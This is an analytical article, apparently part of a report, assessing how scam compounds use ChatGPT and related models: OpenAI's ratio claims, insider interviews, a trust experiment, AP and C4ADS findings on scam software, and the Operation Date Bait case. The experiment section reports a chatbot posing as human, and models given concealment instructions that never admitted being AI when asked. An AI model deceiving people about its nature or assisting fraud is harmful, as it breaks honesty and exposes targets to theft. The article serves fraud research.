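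### Three scam checks for every scam use?

OpenAI also presents ChatGPT as a defence against fraud. According to *Event Recap*, OpenAI's account of a talk by Stubbs (Dreazen, 2025), Stubbs once pasted a suspicious job offer from a Cambodian number into ChatGPT and asked whether it was a scam. ChatGPT flagged the urgent language, the suspicious links and the requests for deposits.

OpenAI estimated in October that such checks outnumber scam uses by up to three to one. This is hard to interpret because a "use" could be a message, a conversation or a person. In his talk, Stubbs compared "interactions" with "attempts by scammers to misuse it". Dreazen's summary leaves out "up to", which turns a maximum into a plain estimate.

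The ratio also implies that scammers use ChatGPT a lot. OpenAI wrote that people check for scams "millions of times a month", which means at least two million. If there are at most three checks for each scam use, and OpenAI counted both in the same way, two million checks imply at least 670,000 scam uses a month. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter linked from the report, puts scam checks higher, at about 15 million messages a month. On the same assumptions, scammers would be sending ChatGPT at least five million messages a month.

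A worker who has ChatGPT translate 200 messages a day, 25 days a month, sends 5,000 messages a month. A thousand such workers could account for all five million messages, so the total doesn't mean there are millions of scammers or victims.

The ratio also doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more harm than it helps to cause. Someone may check a message they were going to delete anyway, and a scammer may translate a greeting that nobody answers. Suppose there are three million checks and one million scam uses in a month. If one check in 1,000 prevents a $1,000 loss, the checks save $3 million. If one scam use in 1,000 leads to a $9,000 loss, the scams cost $9 million, three times what the checks save. Other assumptions would reverse the result, and OpenAI published no figures that would help to choose between them.

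A fair comparison would also account for what scammers and the people checking for scams would have done without ChatGPT. Some people who asked it about a suspicious message would otherwise have asked a relative or searched the web, and some scammers would have used another translation program. OpenAI wrote that it had seen ChatGPT correctly identify every scam operation in the report for at least some users. The company did not say how often ChatGPT wrongly reassured someone, or how many people kept their money because of its advice.

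## How much ChatGPT added: interviews, an experiment and purpose-built software

OpenAI concluded that all the scam operations it had banned in 2025 "primarily used AI as a scaling and efficiency tool". When the company briefed reporters, Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering, said every case it had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, called AI "new tools to do the same old job".

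In the written report, OpenAI limits its finding of no "novel offensive capabilities" to the hacking cases, so for scams the claim rests on what Flossman told reporters.

### Why efficiency matters

A tool that only saves time can still do a lot of harm. Suppose a scam compound has 100 workers who each deal with 50 targets a month, and 2% of the targets pay an average of $5,000. The compound takes in $500,000 a month. If ChatGPT lets each worker deal with 100 targets and nothing else changes, including the scammers' techniques, it takes in $1 million.

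In practice the other numbers may change too. Gressel and colleagues found that workers drop targets who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply, because building trust takes a lot of time. If a model shortens that work, they can pursue less promising people. The share of targets who pay might then fall while the total rises.

Senior staff may also be a bottleneck. Most insiders told Gressel and colleagues that ordinary workers hand victims over to senior staff when it is time to take the money. If those staff are already busy, doubling the number of prospects will not double the takings. Managers might instead bring in the same amount with fewer workers.

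### Accounts from inside the compounds

One Burmese man was already being forced to run romance scams in a compound when ChatGPT was released in 2022, and he told Reuters that it transformed his job. He said he could court dozens of targets at once with AI-generated poems and flirtatious messages, and he thought the writing made victims "trust more in us".

His account leaves out how many people he dealt with before and how much they paid. Fan, the young Chinese man who defrauded Germans in 2021, already had ten phones. A worker who went from ten conversations to thirty would have tripled his reach, but one already running dozens may mainly have become more fluent.

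Duncan Okindo, the Kenyan who posed as a Texan rancher, had orders to keep at least ten conversations going and to persuade two estate agents a day to deposit money. He told Reuters that ChatGPT supplied the local expressions he needed to pass as an American. He also used it to improvise new approaches, and some worked even on people who had already lost money to fraud.

ChatGPT added little to what the industry could do, since criminal groups could already buy workers who wrote good English. But it let Okindo, on his first trip abroad, play a part that he might not have managed alone. Managers can therefore choose from a much larger pool of workers, which may matter more to them than any improvement in the messages.

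Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers added detailed questions about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work.

The researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and workers from the same compound probably used the same tools. ChatGPT use is unlikely to be rare among compounds, but the result doesn't prove that every compound uses it.

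The insiders described much the same tasks as OpenAI did: translating, polishing drafts, and writing replies from a pasted chat history. Fewer than 35% described experiments with automation, such as using a model to answer several victims at once. This use would probably do the most to increase the number of victims each worker could handle, but it may still have been uncommon in 2025.

None of the insiders described a fully automated scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the API, the paid connection that lets other software send requests to a model. Copying and pasting to and from ChatGPT is much cheaper, and Okindo said many of his fellow workers used the free version. Gressel and colleagues expect falling API prices and police raids to eventually make automation more attractive than trafficked labour.

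They also describe 87% of scam labour as routine conversation that a model could readily take over. This figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building. Other compounds may divide the work differently, and nobody tested how many of these workers a model could replace.

### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build trust on its own. They told 22 volunteers they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a program that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic.

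The researchers had to make the program's messaging look human. It split long replies into bursts, added small typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. If a conversation lapsed, it checked whether the volunteer had already said goodnight before sending another message. On the fourth day it pretended to be ill, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

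The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner. The gap in the overall score, an average of several questionnaires, had a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if volunteers trusted both partners equally. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust. On reliability and on trust in online conversation, its lead was too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. Volunteers also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and 46% installed its app, compared with 18% who installed the human partner's.

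A few volunteers suspected that their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. One accepted the explanation that "he" was typing between work projects. The program had instructions not to reveal that it was an AI. In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instructions and asked each model 100 times whether it was an AI. None of the replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

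The installation result is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to about 10 of the 22 volunteers installing the AI's app and about 4 installing the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but they report statistical tests only for the trust scores. Each volunteer had both partners, so a suitable test would count only people who installed one app and not the other. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four and the p-value is about 0.18, so the difference could easily be chance.

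The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred the other partner's productivity app. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers may have installed an app to help with the research, and few people would risk their savings for that reason.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The researchers attribute this to lack of time or interest, but people who lose interest in two online strangers are probably harder to scam than those who stay for the week. The human partners were university recruits with six hours' training. Compound workers may have months of practice and face beatings if they fail, and the researchers acknowledge that real scammers would probably have done better. The models are several generations old, and newer ones might also have done better.

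Even if run perfectly, this experiment could not measure how much ChatGPT added to the scams in OpenAI's report. It compared a person with a machine, but most of the banned scammers were people using ChatGPT. All the chats were in English, so the experiment did not test translation, the scammers' most common use of ChatGPT. A closer test would have two groups of workers write to people whose language they did not know, one group using ChatGPT and the other an ordinary translation program.

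### Software with the models built in

Some compounds now use software so that workers don't have to copy text into a chatbot. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examined two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. Di Girolamo wrote the report for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies security threats, which worked with the Associated Press and the PBS documentary series FRONTLINE. The sellers advertised the software, mostly on the messaging app Telegram, as help for Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and at least one accepted cryptocurrency.

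One product, KT Smart Translation, lets a worker run accounts on 14 platforms from one program and translates the chats. The worker can choose ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL or the Korean service Papago for the translation. Supervisors can have the chat logs translated into Chinese at any time.

This choice of translators suggests that ChatGPT's advantage in translation alone is modest. If it were far better, the developers would have less reason to include the others, although they might have included them for their price, speed or language coverage. One compound worker praised ChatGPT's control of emotional tone, which may matter more for a love letter than for a question about someone's job.

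Building a translator into the chat program may save more time than switching translators. If a worker handles 300 messages a shift and spends 20 seconds on each moving text between windows, built-in translation saves 100 minutes. Google Translate would save the same time if it were built in, so this gain comes from the chat software and not from ChatGPT.

Other features do depend on a language model. KT includes a role-play chatbot, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, that retains facts workers give it about a profession and suggests suitable replies. A worker posing as an engineer could get answers in character without leaving the chat, and could also consult a web-search bot or Google's Gemini.

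The second set of tools came from a company called 007TG. Its SCRM Champion program handles 15 platforms, generates automatic replies through OpenAI's API, and tracks changes in a target's mood. A 2024 job advertisement for an engineer to build the program listed a way to check whether a colleague had already contacted the same person. Another 007TG tool, CloudSeven, takes random screenshots of workers' screens and uses AI to write reports on their behaviour. It can connect to more than 20 families of models or model providers.

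Di Girolamo could establish more about what the software offered than about how scammers used it. He had access only to the user-facing code of KT and CloudSeven, and SCRM Champion's code was encrypted. It is unclear which models, if any, CloudSeven's monitoring component used. 007TG shut down in December 2025, blaming hackers.

AP's *US tech powers global scam industry* describes one worker's experience with such software. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, to a centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each victim fall in love. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets from at least 17 countries in one month.

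That is more than 1,600 people a day, so most of them probably received little more than an opening message. A scammer can send messages in bulk without a language model, but needs a good translator to talk with a pastry chef in Turkey and a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan during the same shift. Automatic replies would make those conversations much easier.

This largely fits OpenAI's description of AI added to existing playbooks. Scammers already used invented experts, passed victims to their bosses and worked under close supervision. The software lets one person do more of that work and makes it easier for a manager to oversee people whose languages he does not speak. OpenAI's October chapter does not mention such specialised software, so its conclusion may fit scammers who copy and paste better than it fits the most automated compounds.

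OpenAI and Google told AP that they had robust programmes to stop scammers from abusing their tools. OpenAI banned three accounts it identified from AP's information. The number is hard to interpret, because an account might belong to one worker or to a developer whose software serves thousands. AP found no evidence that the technology companies had broken the law.

### Operation Date Bait

In February 2026 OpenAI described a more automated scam than any in its October report. The Cambodian network behind it, which OpenAI called Operation Date Bait, ran a fake dating service and used both ordinary ChatGPT accounts and the API. The scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Men who clicked reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered them a choice of women and relationships and sent them to Telegram.

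There, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both handled the conversation. Later a "mentor" took over and pressed the man to complete paid "missions", such as supporting a woman in a competition. Finally the scammers invented fees to get one last large payment. In one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah, roughly $1,200, although OpenAI's caption gives the amount as $12,000.

The division of labour matches what insiders told Gressel and colleagues. Software handled the first contact and some of the flirting, while people stayed involved when money was at stake. The case also suggests that API costs did not deter every group from automating at least the early stages.

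OpenAI estimated the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI believed the targeted advertisements had done much to attract victims. It judged that how a scam reaches people plays a significant role in its success, however much AI it uses.

### Comparing takings

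Scammers who bought the software that AP and C4ADS investigated took in tens of millions of dollars, according to payment records that TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency analysis firm, examined for AP. That income shows that some of the buyers were serious criminals, but not how much of it came from using the software, because AP reported no figure for similar groups that had not bought it.

Finding such a group would be difficult, since large and well-run operations are more likely to buy software and would earn more even without it. Suppose groups with the software have 500 workers and take $4 million each, while groups without it have 125 workers and take $1 million. The buyers earn four times as much, but both earn $8,000 per worker, so the software may have added nothing. Even comparing groups of equal size would measure the effect of the whole package, including bulk messaging and tools for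 avoiding account bans.

Comparing fraud losses across years has a similar problem. Di Girolamo notes that reported losses in the United States rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024. ChatGPT was released in that period, but the totals cover all kinds of fraud, including many that involved neither scam compounds nor AI.

OpenAI came closer to a useful comparison when it examined a covert influence campaign. Some of the campaign's AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI inferred that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI. But it compared AI-written posts only with one another, so it could not tell whether posts written by people would have done better or worse.

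The scammers may have better data. Date Bait's managers used ChatGPT to track how separate departments performed. Similar records from before and after a team started using ChatGPT, if they included the actual payments, would give a much better estimate of how much it added.
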